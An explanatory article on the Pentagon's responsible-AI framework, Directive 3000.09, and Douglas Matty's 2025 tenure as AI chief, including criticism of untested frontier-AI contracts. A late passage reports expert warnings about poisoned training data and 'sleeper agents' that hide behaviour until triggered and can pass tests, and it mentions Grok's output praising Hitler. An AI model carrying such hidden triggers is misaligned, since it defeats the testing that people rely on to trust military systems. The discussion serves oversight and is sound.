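# Douglas Matty and the Pentagon's responsible AI commitments

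## What the Pentagon had promised by April 2025

Douglas Matty served as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer from April to December 2025. When he arrived, the Pentagon had spent five years putting in writing how it would use artificial intelligence responsibly. The main texts were five ethical principles from 2020, a directive on autonomy in weapons that was rewritten in January 2023, and the Responsible AI Toolkit, a guide for project teams from November 2023. Officials must follow the directive before a new autonomous weapon reaches troops, but a project team could ignore the Toolkit without breaking a rule. Whether the Pentagon later gave up safeguards for speed therefore depends partly on which safeguards had covered a given system.

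### The office

Matty's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), promotes the use of data and AI across the department. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, formed it in 2022 from several smaller bodies. These included the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had coordinated military AI projects since 2018; the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists; an analytics office from the comptroller's staff; and the chief data officer's staff.

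Under the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the AI chief reports to the deputy secretary and leads the department's policy on data and AI. In the memorandum, Hicks also told the office to break down barriers to adoption. She allowed its head to request waivers of department rules that affected its digital projects, and whoever owned the rule had to answer within a set time. CDAO was therefore responsible for both speeding up AI and writing policy for it from the day it opened.

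John Sherman ran the office as acting chief until Craig Martell took over in June 2022. Radha Plumb followed from April 2024 to January 2025.

### The five AI ethical principles

In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The defense secretary adopted all five principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. They cover office software as well as combat systems, and CDAO's *A Closer Look* states each in one sentence.

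"Responsible" means that department personnel must use appropriate judgment and care. They remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use, so a commander who acts on a machine's recommendation is still responsible for that decision.

Under the "equitable" principle, the Pentagon committed to taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. For a developer, this mostly means examining the data closely, for instance to see whether some group of people or type of terrain hardly appears in it. The principle covers only unintended bias, so it still allows a target recognition system to treat a tank differently from a school bus, as such a system must.

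To make a system "traceable", developers must use methods, data sources and documents that others can audit. The people who work with the system must also understand the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it. Even if a tool works well, a commander who does not know when it tends to go wrong does not meet this standard.

To be "reliable", an AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test the capability's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it exists. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which people buy largely because nobody has to define its uses in advance.

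The "governable" principle requires engineers to design systems that do their intended job while detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. Someone must also be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principles are department policy, since the secretary adopted them and phrased them as things the department "will" do. But they contain no threshold, deadline or named reviewer, and two of them rely heavily on the word "appropriate". Such a principle is hard to fail until somebody turns it into a requirement. Hicks started doing that in June 2022 with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 lines of work across the department. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), which announced the guide for project teams, presents the guide as a key product of the plan.

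### The Toolkit, stage by stage

The Toolkit is a public website with a long questionnaire called the SHIELD assessment and a list of more than 70 software tools that help a team answer it. Most are ordinary open-source tools. CDAO described the Toolkit as a "minimum viable product" that it would keep improving. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the guide on the site, gives the example of a team that wants its object-tracking project to meet the governable principle. The team would choose tools that estimate how well the system can judge a particular case, such as software that flags images unlike those the system was trained on.

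Project teams fill in the questionnaire themselves. CDAO has tagged each item with the jobs it concerns, such as program manager, data engineer and test specialist. The tags also show who does the work, who is accountable for it and who only needs to be informed. Someone who builds a small tool alone has several of these roles.

CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, where RAI stands for responsible AI, divides a project into seven stages, from first idea to retirement. At intake, before any design work, CDAO asks the team to find the applicable laws and policies, name a senior owner for the legal, ethical and safety risks, and describe the intended use. The team also decides how much direct human control the finished system will need.

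In the next stage, ideation, the team turns the military need into technical specifications and considers what could go wrong. CDAO asks the team about unintended uses and which automated decisions will need a person's approval. The team records each worry in a "statement of concern" of one or two sentences and tracks it for the life of the project.

In the assessment stage, the team gives every concern a measure of success and failure. It also examines where its data came from, whether the data is out of date, and whether AI suits the task. If some concerns still lack an adequate answer, CDAO tells the team to repeat the first two stages.

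The next stage is development or purchase, for which CDAO's *Executive Summary* lists only two steps: build in a way to check the system later, and update the paperwork. It gives more attention to testing, where CDAO wants to know how the system handles adversarial attack, poisoned data, human error and deliberate misuse. CDAO also recommends red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) "if applicable".

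Before deployment, CDAO asks whether the system works on the actual hardware in an operational setting, whether users have had training in its limits, and whether there is a way to report incidents that protects whistleblowers. After deployment, the team monitors the system, retrains it when necessary and plans for its retirement.

The team can score risks using CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*. Assessors sort risks into six categories (social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability). They rate each risk's probability in four bands, from "very unlikely" (up to about 20%) to "very likely" (above about 80%), and its consequence on four levels, from minor to extreme. In CDAO's worked example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. After the team adopts a mitigation and judges the event very unlikely, the score falls to 4. If one AI system depends on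 another, part of the other system's risk carries over. For example, a social risk total of 7 in a system with 30% influence adds 2.1 to the total of the system it influences.

The project's decision maker sets the acceptable level of risk. CDAO suggests, as one possibility, that every risk should score below 6 and every category below 30 in total, with no risk of harm to people or the environment. Under the 6-point limit, the extreme risk in the example falls from double the maximum to well within the acceptable range because the team revised its own guess about probability, which the scoring records but does not check.

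CDAO states that the Toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. CDAO marks the most important questions as "gates", which a team should deal with before it moves to the next stage, but projects often have to decide for themselves what passing a gate means. In the short version of the questionnaire, an open gate means only that progress "is not recommended". If a risk score stays above the limit, the team should "escalate" the decision to field the system, but CDAO doesn't specify to whom. The website doesn't keep the answers, and CDAO warns users that their own download is the only copy, so a poor result on the site need never reach CDAO.

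Other rules can stop a project. In an undated version of the ideation questions, CDAO reminds teams that they need an authority to operate, the formal permission by which a designated official accepts the risk of running a system. Lawyers may also have to review the project. The Toolkit helps teams prepare for these requirements, which apply whether or not they use it.

In December 2024, four months before Matty took over, the office added a version for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. It kept most of the original questions, added 33 tools, and began with a screening step to determine whether generative AI is the right technology for the job. In CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), Plumb argued that faster use of AI requires leaders and troops to trust it, and that turning rules into a toolkit helps the department deploy new capabilities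 rapidly.

### Directive 3000.09

The department's policy on weapons is much firmer. It issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the version in force when Matty arrived was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is based on the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

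Both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels". The phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every strike, because the directive includes a process for authorizing weapons that fire without that approval. People may instead exercise judgment earlier, when they design the weapon, plan a mission or decide to switch it on. Some of the surrounding requirements are more specific. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

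Both kinds of weapon also need rigorous testing, whichever purchasing route the military uses. Engineers verify the hardware and software, then testers try the whole system under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected emergent behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Later changes need new tests to make sure that safety features still work. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing independently of the weapon's developers, sets the standards for these trials and approves the test plans of major programs. The Department of Defense accepts some risk, defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

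Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must approve at each review. Two of them are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports them.

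Before development, the reviewers verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require test plans, a preliminary legal review and, for weapons with AI, a plan for staying consistent with the five ethical principles. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, the legal review is complete, operators are trained, and a system is in place to monitor changes that could cause failures. A later version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

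The exemptions are fairly specific:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects (a ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles is the obvious case);
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
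- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming.

These weapons are exempt from the senior review but still have to meet the standards on human judgment and testing. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems.

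In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. As worded, the waiver covers only the review requirements, so the testing rules and the human judgment standard still apply.

It is hard to tell how much the reviews had constrained anyone by 2025. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch, in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks of such weapons. It also cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review since 2012. When civil society groups asked about this in January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Few weapons may have met the criteria for review by then, or the department may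 have kept the reviews quiet. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) viewed the revision more favorably. They said it added a flowchart and a working group that made a vague procedure usable, but no major new limits.

The under secretary for policy is responsible for the directive, so an AI chief cannot rewrite it. Nor is an AI chief among the officials who approve or reject a weapon. In its supporting role, CDAO monitors the AI in these weapons, advises the secretary, sends a member to the working group and issues guidance on how to test AI components. It also sets policy on how to show that an AI system follows the ethical principles. That is probably the most important of these powers, since the senior reviewers must check for consistency with the principles and CDAO helps decide what counts as consistent. An AI chief could make that check stricter or looser without changing the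 directive.

### A planning model and a weapon

The Pentagon might want a language model that reads intelligence reports and drafts operation plans, which staff officers then edit. It might also want a drone that flies to an area, searches for armored vehicles of a certain model and destroys the ones it finds, with no input after launch.

| | Planning model | Drone | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles | Apply | Apply, and senior reviewers check for them | Department policy, but without thresholds |
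| Responsible AI Toolkit | Available, with a generative AI version | Available, and useful as paperwork for the reviews | Voluntary |
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not apply | Applies, with testing and two senior reviews | Binding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews |

The drone is autonomous under the directive because a model of vehicle does not count as a specific target group. The exemptions for defensive weapons do not apply because the drone attacks, even if an operator can abort the attack. Its developers need three signatures before formal development, then realistic tests and three more signatures before fielding. If they later extend the software to a substantially different set of targets, they must repeat this process.

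The planning model faces far less review. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so no under secretary has to approve the model and the testing chapter does not cover it. It still needs an authority to operate, and a commander who adopts one of its plans remains bound by the law of war. The principles also apply in full, and "reliable" means that someone should define the model's uses and test it within them. But the detailed instructions for doing so are in the Toolkit, which is optional and was written by CDAO. An AI chief who wanted to move faster would have had a great deal of power over that guidance but little over the drone's reviews.

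The distinction between the two can be unclear. Suppose the planning model starts to produce ranked lists of targets, and the military connects it to the system that fires. The Department of Defense lists identifying and prioritizing targets for an operator among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. If the model counted as part of the weapon, the testing rules and the human judgment standard would apply to it, but the senior review would not as long as an operator chose the targets. If it counted as office software whose output the weapon uses, none of the directive would apply. The directive doesn't settle which it is, and it refers readers to the department's general dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

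## Matty's statements on testing, trust and speed, 2020 to June 2025

For several years before he took over CDAO, Matty's work included software that picks out possible targets and passes them to a person. He led the Army's AI task force during that period and made his fullest statements on trust in AI. In his first ten weeks at the Pentagon, he testified before Congress and opened a meeting of allied defense officials.

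### From the Army to CDAO

Matty's official Department of War biography, *Douglas “Doug” Matty*, lists a computer engineering degree from West Point, a master's in applied mathematics and a doctorate in engineering systems from MIT. (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Matty spent 30 years as an Army officer, working in air defense artillery and in operations research, which uses mathematical models to compare military options.

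According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Matty became deputy director of the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force when the Army set it up in 2018. He directed it from September 2020 to December 2022. In roughly the same years he founded and led the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, which develops and coordinates AI for the service. He has also been an adjunct engineer at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. He came to CDAO from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, where he directed research on AI and autonomy.

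Matty was due to start at CDAO on April 21, 2025, according to an internal email reported in DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon’s next CDAO* (2025). Margie Palmieri, the deputy who had been running the office, wrote in the email that an early appointment would help the department "better accelerate and scale the adoption" of data and AI. The article contains no statement by Matty.

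### Keeping a person in the loop

Fox News published an interview with Matty while he was still the task force's deputy director. He talked about predicting when Black Hawk helicopters would need maintenance and about robotic combat vehicles. He said the Army already had vehicles that could follow a leader and now wanted "operationally relevant autonomy so things can maneuver in combat". Neither Matty nor the interviewer brought up ethics or trust.

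He said much more about human control in May 2021, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence* (2021). Project Convergence is an annual Army exercise for new technology. In the fall 2020 exercise, the task force had tried out Aided Threat Recognition, software that searches sensor data for possible threats and alerts a person. Matty said the experiment had shown that "having that person in the loop is not a huge time sink", despite many people's fear that a human decision-maker would slow such a system so much that an enemy without human oversight would win.

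Matty explained that the software sent the user very little. It held back the streaming video and the many doubtful detections, and passed on only what the user needed to take the next step. He said the system had sped up the mission by presenting the right information "at the appropriate level of confidence".

The task force planned to go further in the 2021 exercise. Machines would first share data in what Matty called an "AI COP" (common operating picture), which could track far more contacts than a person could. According to Breaking Defense, the software would then decide what to show a human by combining reports from several sensors, sending other sensors to check, and calculating how likely a contact was to be real. If radar, an infrared sensor and a camera all find a tank in the same place, the tank is less likely to be an inflatable decoy.

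The software also estimates how surprising a report is. Information theorists measure surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a sighting with an estimated probability of one half carries one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand sighting carries about ten. A possible enemy commando team just behind headquarters would therefore deserve a person's attention even if the evidence for it was ambiguous.

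Matty's claim about speed is plausible, but he gave no times or error rates in the interview. The claim also leaves open how well the operator can correct the software. Suppose the sensors pick up 1,000 contacts, 20 of which are real threats, and the software passes on 30, 18 of them real. The operator has 970 fewer contacts to check and can still reject the 12 false alarms, but never sees the two threats that the software filtered out. Only testing the software beforehand on data with known answers can reveal such misses.

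Matty acknowledged that the machines would track much more than they showed anyone, but said this was already normal. A missile defense radar, for example, may ignore slow, low-flying objects because its designers built it to find ballistic missiles. The reply is partly fair, but the designers of such a radar know what it ignores. A learned confidence score can be wrong in ways nobody chose, especially in places unlike those in its training data. Matty said there were "well understood and successfully implemented approaches" to handling such uncertainty. In the published interview, he did not name them or say how the Army had tested them.

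With Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor VISIMO, the task force built a common platform of reusable algorithms, test data and development tools, as described in Breaking Defense's *Army Builds AI Development Toolkit For All Domain Ops*.

### What Matty meant by trust

At a military logistics event sometime between October 2021 and December 2022, Matty said the Army had to build trust among its soldiers. GovCIO Media's *Army Focusing AI Deployment Around Leadership, Culture of Trust* quoted him as wanting soldiers to be "comfortable" with an AI capability and to understand how it works and why it is useful to them. He said the Army had developed a course that future users could take before the AI tools arrived, which taught them that an AI system needs good, curated data. Specialists he called "master gunners" would advise commanders and teach soldiers to recognize when the systems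 were working well.

Matty's quoted remarks combine two aims. Making soldiers comfortable with a tool gets them to use it, whether or not it is any good. Teaching them to recognize when it is working also helps them notice when it isn't, so they can stop relying on it. The second aim is close to the "traceable" principle, which requires personnel to understand the technology they use, although Matty did not mention the principle in these remarks.

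The center that Matty founded later had a chief AI ethics officer, David Barnes. In February 2024, more than a year after Matty had left, Barnes told a conference that the center was writing a responsible AI strategy covering how the Army builds and uses AI (DefenseScoop, 2024). His remarks describe the center in 2024 and are weak evidence about Matty, since it is unclear whether Matty helped create Barnes's post. There is no known statement by Matty from his Army years on the five AI ethical principles or Directive 3000.09, so his opinion of them at the time is unknown.

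### The hearing of May 8, 2025

Seventeen days after he was due to start, Matty appeared before the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The other witness was Katie Arrington, who was performing the duties of the department's chief information officer. The recording, the Department of Defense's *DOD Officials Discuss IT and AI Posture With House Committee* (2025), lasts 66 minutes. The newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025) summarized the hearing, paraphrasing Matty throughout, so it is a reasonable guide to the topics he covered but not to his exact words.

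In his opening statement, Matty set out a strategy to enable, accelerate and scale digital capabilities through common standards, hiring and investment in infrastructure. He wanted CDAO to work with industry, research organizations and the department's information officers to overcome obstacles to deployment. He also called data and AI essential to readiness and deterrence, and promised to be transparent with Congress.

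Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had said at the start that he wanted to hear how CDAO was guiding ethical and responsible AI, but in Nimitz Tech's account his questions were about MIT and federal research funding. Eugene Vindman, another Democrat, said the department had to weigh fast decisions against its "obligations on the law of war", and asked how it was doing so.

Matty, less than three weeks into the job, answered that the department had a responsible AI framework with legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, and that it cooperated with other countries through a 16-nation AI council. He thus presented the framework to Congress as still in place. But listing the kinds of safeguard did not explain what happens when one of them would delay a system, which was roughly Vindman's question. The newsletter reports no example from Matty and does not identify the official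 who decides in such cases.

Jeff Crank, a Republican, asked how AI could work quickly where an enemy disrupts communications. Matty said the department was prioritizing "AI at echelon", meaning AI available at each level of command, with autonomy that keeps working when a unit loses its connection to central systems. Nimitz Tech adds in its highlights that this would happen under continued oversight and in line with the laws of war, but attributes that assurance to the department as a whole.

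Matty's 2021 argument does not cover this situation. Aided Threat Recognition could easily include a person because it sent so little data, but it still needed a connection. If an enemy cuts the connection and nobody is beside the machine, people have to exercise their judgment before the machine sets off, as Directive 3000.09 permits for weapons that meet its requirements. However, plenty of disconnected AI, such as software that sorts images on board a drone, would never fire anything. The summary does not record which kind Matty had in mind.

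Rich McCormick asked how the department could streamline its AI contracts to compete with authoritarian states. Matty said that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, concentrated on speed, while CDAO made sure that the underlying systems could grow without becoming bottlenecks. When George Whitesides asked how the department finds uses for AI, Matty said that it combined strategy from the top with reports from operators about gaps in what they could do. He also told the chairman, Don Bacon, that the department's project to connect data across the services for joint command was on a successful path.

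Nimitz Tech reports no statement by Matty on test and evaluation, the Responsible AI Toolkit or Directive 3000.09. Its only mention of red-teaming is in an answer from Arrington about defending computer networks. A newsletter can easily leave out a sentence on testing from an hour of talk or a prepared statement, so Matty may still have addressed the subject.

### Comparison with Craig Martell

Martell had appeared before the same subcommittee in March 2023, nine months after he became AI chief. His written testimony, CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023), is mostly about data quality, analytics and staff. One paragraph describes the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of software meant to measure how competent AI models are, how well they hold up under changed conditions and deliberate attack, and whether people can understand and trust their outputs. In another, Martell called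 trust the "desired end state" of responsible AI and said CDAO was leading or taking part in more than 40 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan. The two paragraphs make up roughly a tenth of the text.

Six months later, responsible AI and bias took up about a third of Martell's testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee. *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (Martell, 2023) listed all five principles and traced them to the Constitution, the law of war and privacy protections. Martell promised a "human fail-safe" during development and after deployment, with ways for troops to report unpredicted behavior. He also described checking data for errors and for categories with too few examples.

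| | Martell, March 2023 | Martell, September 2023 | Matty, May 2025, in Nimitz Tech's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI ethical principles | Not listed | All five named | No mention reported |
| Testing | A paragraph on testing software | Data checks and shared testing tools | No mention reported |
| Human control | Only whether people can understand and trust outputs | Human fail-safe | No specific measure reported |
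| Law of war | Not mentioned | One basis of the principles | Discussed in reply to Vindman |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No mention reported |
| Work with other countries | NATO, close intelligence allies and a 16-nation partnership | NATO, the United Nations and others | A 16-nation council |

Neither of Martell's statements mentions the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO had not yet released. Both also omit the directive, though the department had revised it only months earlier. That omission doesn't suggest that Martell wanted to abandon the directive, because another office was responsible for it and neither hearing was mainly about weapons.

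The difference between Martell's two statements is another reason for caution. He did not list the principles in the first but gave them their own section in the second, later that year, probably because the first committee wanted a general account of the office and the second had asked how federal agencies were using AI. Matty's hearing resembled the first. Even with his full text, fewer words on responsible AI than in September 2023 would be weak evidence that he cared less about it.

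Martell had also emphasized speed, telling the subcommittee in March 2023 that CDAO's mission was "accelerating DoD adoption" of data and AI and that he wanted to "enhance, accelerate, and scale" their use. Two of those three verbs reappear in the summary of Matty's opening statement two years later. Matty's attention to autonomy that works without a connection looks new, since Martell's statements did not discuss it. However, Matty was answering a question from Crank and may not have raised the subject on his own.

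The comparison shows that both men presented responsible AI to Congress as part of a plan to adopt AI faster, but it cannot show how either of them acted when a test threatened a deadline. Officials normally clear prepared testimony with their superiors, so the text may reflect the administration's priorities as much as the witness's own.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

On June 25, 2025, CDAO hosted the eleventh meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum where defense institutions from 16 countries compare their experience with AI. The partnership is very likely the "council" that Matty had mentioned to Vindman. The Pentagon had started it in 2020, so in that part of his answer Matty was describing an arrangement he had inherited.

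The theme was how to get from identifying a use for AI to having an effect with it. Speakers described successes and difficulties with AI and autonomy, and discussed how to put prototypes into practice. CDAO (2025) lists AI ethics among the subjects the forum generally covers, but does not record whether anyone spoke about it in June.

Matty gave the opening remarks, and CDAO published two sentences of them in August. He told the participants that AI in defense had already arrived and that the remaining question was "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically we will do so". These are Matty's own words, unlike the summary of the May hearing. He listed responsibility alongside speed but did not say, in the published sentences, which of the four should take priority if they conflict.

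## The July 2025 contracts and the dispute over testing

On July 14, 2025, nineteen days after Matty opened that meeting, CDAO announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, presenting them alongside one it had awarded OpenAI in June. Each was worth up to $200 million. All four companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Critics soon asked whether anyone in the department had tested the models first.

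### What CDAO bought

CDAO (2025) wanted the companies to help it "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". In an agentic workflow, a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question. For example, generative AI can suggest a vacation itinerary, but an agent could also book the hotel with your credit card (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*).

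Agents are harder to test than chatbots because mistakes can build up from step to step. If a model gets each step of a 20-step workflow right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes the whole task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%. A model's score on single questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a long task.

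CDAO did not specify the mission areas. In 2024 it had listed possible uses of AI, including operational planning, weapons development, intelligence, health records and legal analysis, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop in June that the applications were "yet to be determined", and that the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Anthropic said it would work with the department to identify where frontier AI could do the most good.

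CDAO called its approach "commercial-first", which meant building on products that companies already sold. It made the awards under its own purchasing authority and cited them as proof that the department could buy new technology as fast as it developed.

In the release, Matty said that AI "is transforming the Department's ability to support our warfighters" and to keep its advantage over adversaries. He added that combining commercially available products in "an integrated capabilities approach" would speed up the use of advanced AI in combat tasks, intelligence, business and office systems. He did not mention testing or risk, but his statement was only two sentences long, which is too short to show what he thought about either.

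The rest of the release is CDAO's own text. It mentions risk only once, where CDAO credits frontier AI companies with pioneering efforts to address the technology's benefits and risks. CDAO did not say in the release that the department had assessed any risks itself or would do so. The release does not mention testing, red-teaming or the AI ethical principles.

### The type of contract

News reports disagreed about the type of contract. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would "compete for task orders". DefenseScoop later described the awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency agrees on terms once and then places orders as needed.

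The official contract notice, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), contradicts both. It lists each of that day's three awards as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". The June notice for OpenAI, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces in *HQ08832590012*, has the same wording. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that such an agreement is binding and pays for research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts.

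The notice lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, and does not name xAI. AIQ Phase very probably took the award for xAI, since CDAO announced three new partners that day and the notice lists three awards for the same work.

The department committed $1,999,998 to each company at signing, which is 1% of the ceiling, or about $8 million for all four. OpenAI's record still showed a total of about $2 million when it was last updated, in March 2026. The "$800 million" in many reports was a limit on what the Pentagon might spend. The small sums fit the department's description of the work as prototyping, though OpenAI's spokesperson said the project could lead to a production agreement.

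### What the unnamed official promised

DefenseScoop asked CDAO what it had done to show that the models could be trusted for military uses. An unnamed defense official replied by email, and the outlet printed the full answer in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The official said that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks in its own use cases "as part of" the prototyping effort, and that deployments would comply with security policies and executive orders. In the meantime, the official said, the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" to protect its people, data and mission.

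The official did not say whether anyone had tested the models before the awards, and declined to add anything when DefenseScoop followed up. The official also did not say who would assess the risks, what standard they would use, or what would happen to a prototype that did badly.

The Pentagon gave a similar answer about xAI, whose chatbot Grok had recently praised Adolf Hitler. According to NBC News, officials had at first focused on more established companies and added xAI sometime after March. CDAO did not answer written questions about why they had added it. The Pentagon said in a statement that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs" and that it would manage the risks "throughout the prototype process".

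Matty made neither statement. He is not known to have commented on how the department vetted the four companies' models, so it is unclear whether he approved of these answers or would have said more.

### Shanahan's criticism

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the bodies that became CDAO. He supported experiments with the new models. "Play around with it," he told DefenseScoop. "That's great." But he thought operational use required confidence in the models, which would come partly from the companies' test results and partly from the government's ability to run its own tests.

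He expected people to use the models to analyze intelligence and plan operations. Perhaps only some of these uses would be matters of life and death, but he foresaw "serious consequences" whenever a model made things up. He also worried that an enemy might have corrupted the training data, so that an intelligence assessment reached the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Shanahan also complained about a lack of openness. He said that in his old job he had kept sensitive details from reporters but felt obliged to tell the public about testing. He thought the official could easily have said that CDAO would work closely with the companies on testing and red-teaming. He also noted that President Trump's AI Action Plan, published days after the awards, called for the government to evaluate frontier AI for national security risks.

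Shanahan and the official nearly agree on when to test. If the department tests a workflow during prototyping and fields it only when the results are good, it meets Shanahan's standard. He took the official's reply as a possible sign that officials would assess each experimental use as they ran it. But an assessment helps only if somebody can stop a tool that fails from moving from experiment to operation, and the official did not say who could.

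The promise also covered only the prototypes. In the July release, CDAO said it was already providing commercial models inside the Maven Smart System. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) says the Army has used this software to help it identify and choose targets. That doesn't mean the commercial models were untested or that they chose targets, but some commercial AI was already close to operations when the official described the new work as experimental.

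Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Government testers who have the weights can examine a model's internals and keep a fixed copy. Otherwise, they can still question the model and try to break it, but they depend on the company to tell them when it changes. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It said it did "rigorous safety testing" and had an international certificate for how it manages AI, but gave no details of any testing with or for the department. The other three companies did not respond. In June, an OpenAI executive had said that CDAO was creating a framework for using the company's expertise to "develop and test solutions", so some joint testing was at least planned.

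### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the military even experimenting with the models before an independent assessment of the companies' claims. She accepted that some research contracts might not need test and evaluation, but thought these did because CDAO had said they were for "critical national security challenges".

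She had several reasons to think this had not happened. She said proper testing usually takes much longer than the department had taken over these contracts. Based on public information, she judged that the models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards for critical uses. She also considered commercial models a bigger security threat than models built for the military.

The timing is good evidence that nobody had fully tested the agentic workflows, because the companies had yet to build them. It is weaker evidence that the underlying models were untested. The department had spent almost 18 months studying generative AI through Task Force Lima, Breaking Defense reported, and CDAO could have run shorter checks on particular models without announcing them. In the article, Khlaaf named neither a threshold nor a score that fell short of one, so the claim about defense standards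 is hard to check.

Khlaaf mainly disagrees with the official about whether an experiment can do harm before anyone has assessed it. She gave the example of fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on new data. If they use sensitive military data, an outsider may later be able to extract it from the model's answers. An assessment that finds this problem halfway through the project comes too late to protect the data. She also warned of poisoned training data and of "sleeper agents", hidden behaviors that appear only when triggered.

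I think this is a real gap in the official's answer, although its size depends on the experiment.

A trial that uses real intelligence reports is much riskier than one that uses invented supply records on an isolated network. The official promised to protect the department's data and prevent unauthorized use, but did not say whether any check came before a company's model had access to that data.

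Khlaaf's remedy, independent assessment, also has limits. She said it "guarantees" that no part of a system's pipeline is compromised, which is too strong, because a sleeper agent could behave well in every test that lacks its trigger. In her own example, she attributed Grok's praise of Hitler to new standing instructions from xAI, which a test from the month before would have missed. Catching such changes requires repeated testing, which is closer to the official's phrase "throughout the technology lifecycle" than to a single examination before the award.

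She also worried about using AI for routine office work such as coding and data processing, where small errors can feed into intelligence and then into decisions that harm civilians. Neither the official nor the July release addressed this.

### The cut to the operational test office

As further evidence, Khlaaf noted that the department had recently halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, its independent overseer of weapons trials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut on May 27, 2025, five weeks after Matty was due to start. The office is separate from CDAO, and Matty has made no known statement about the cut.

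With *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum, Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some back after 60 days. Hegseth said he made the cuts because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

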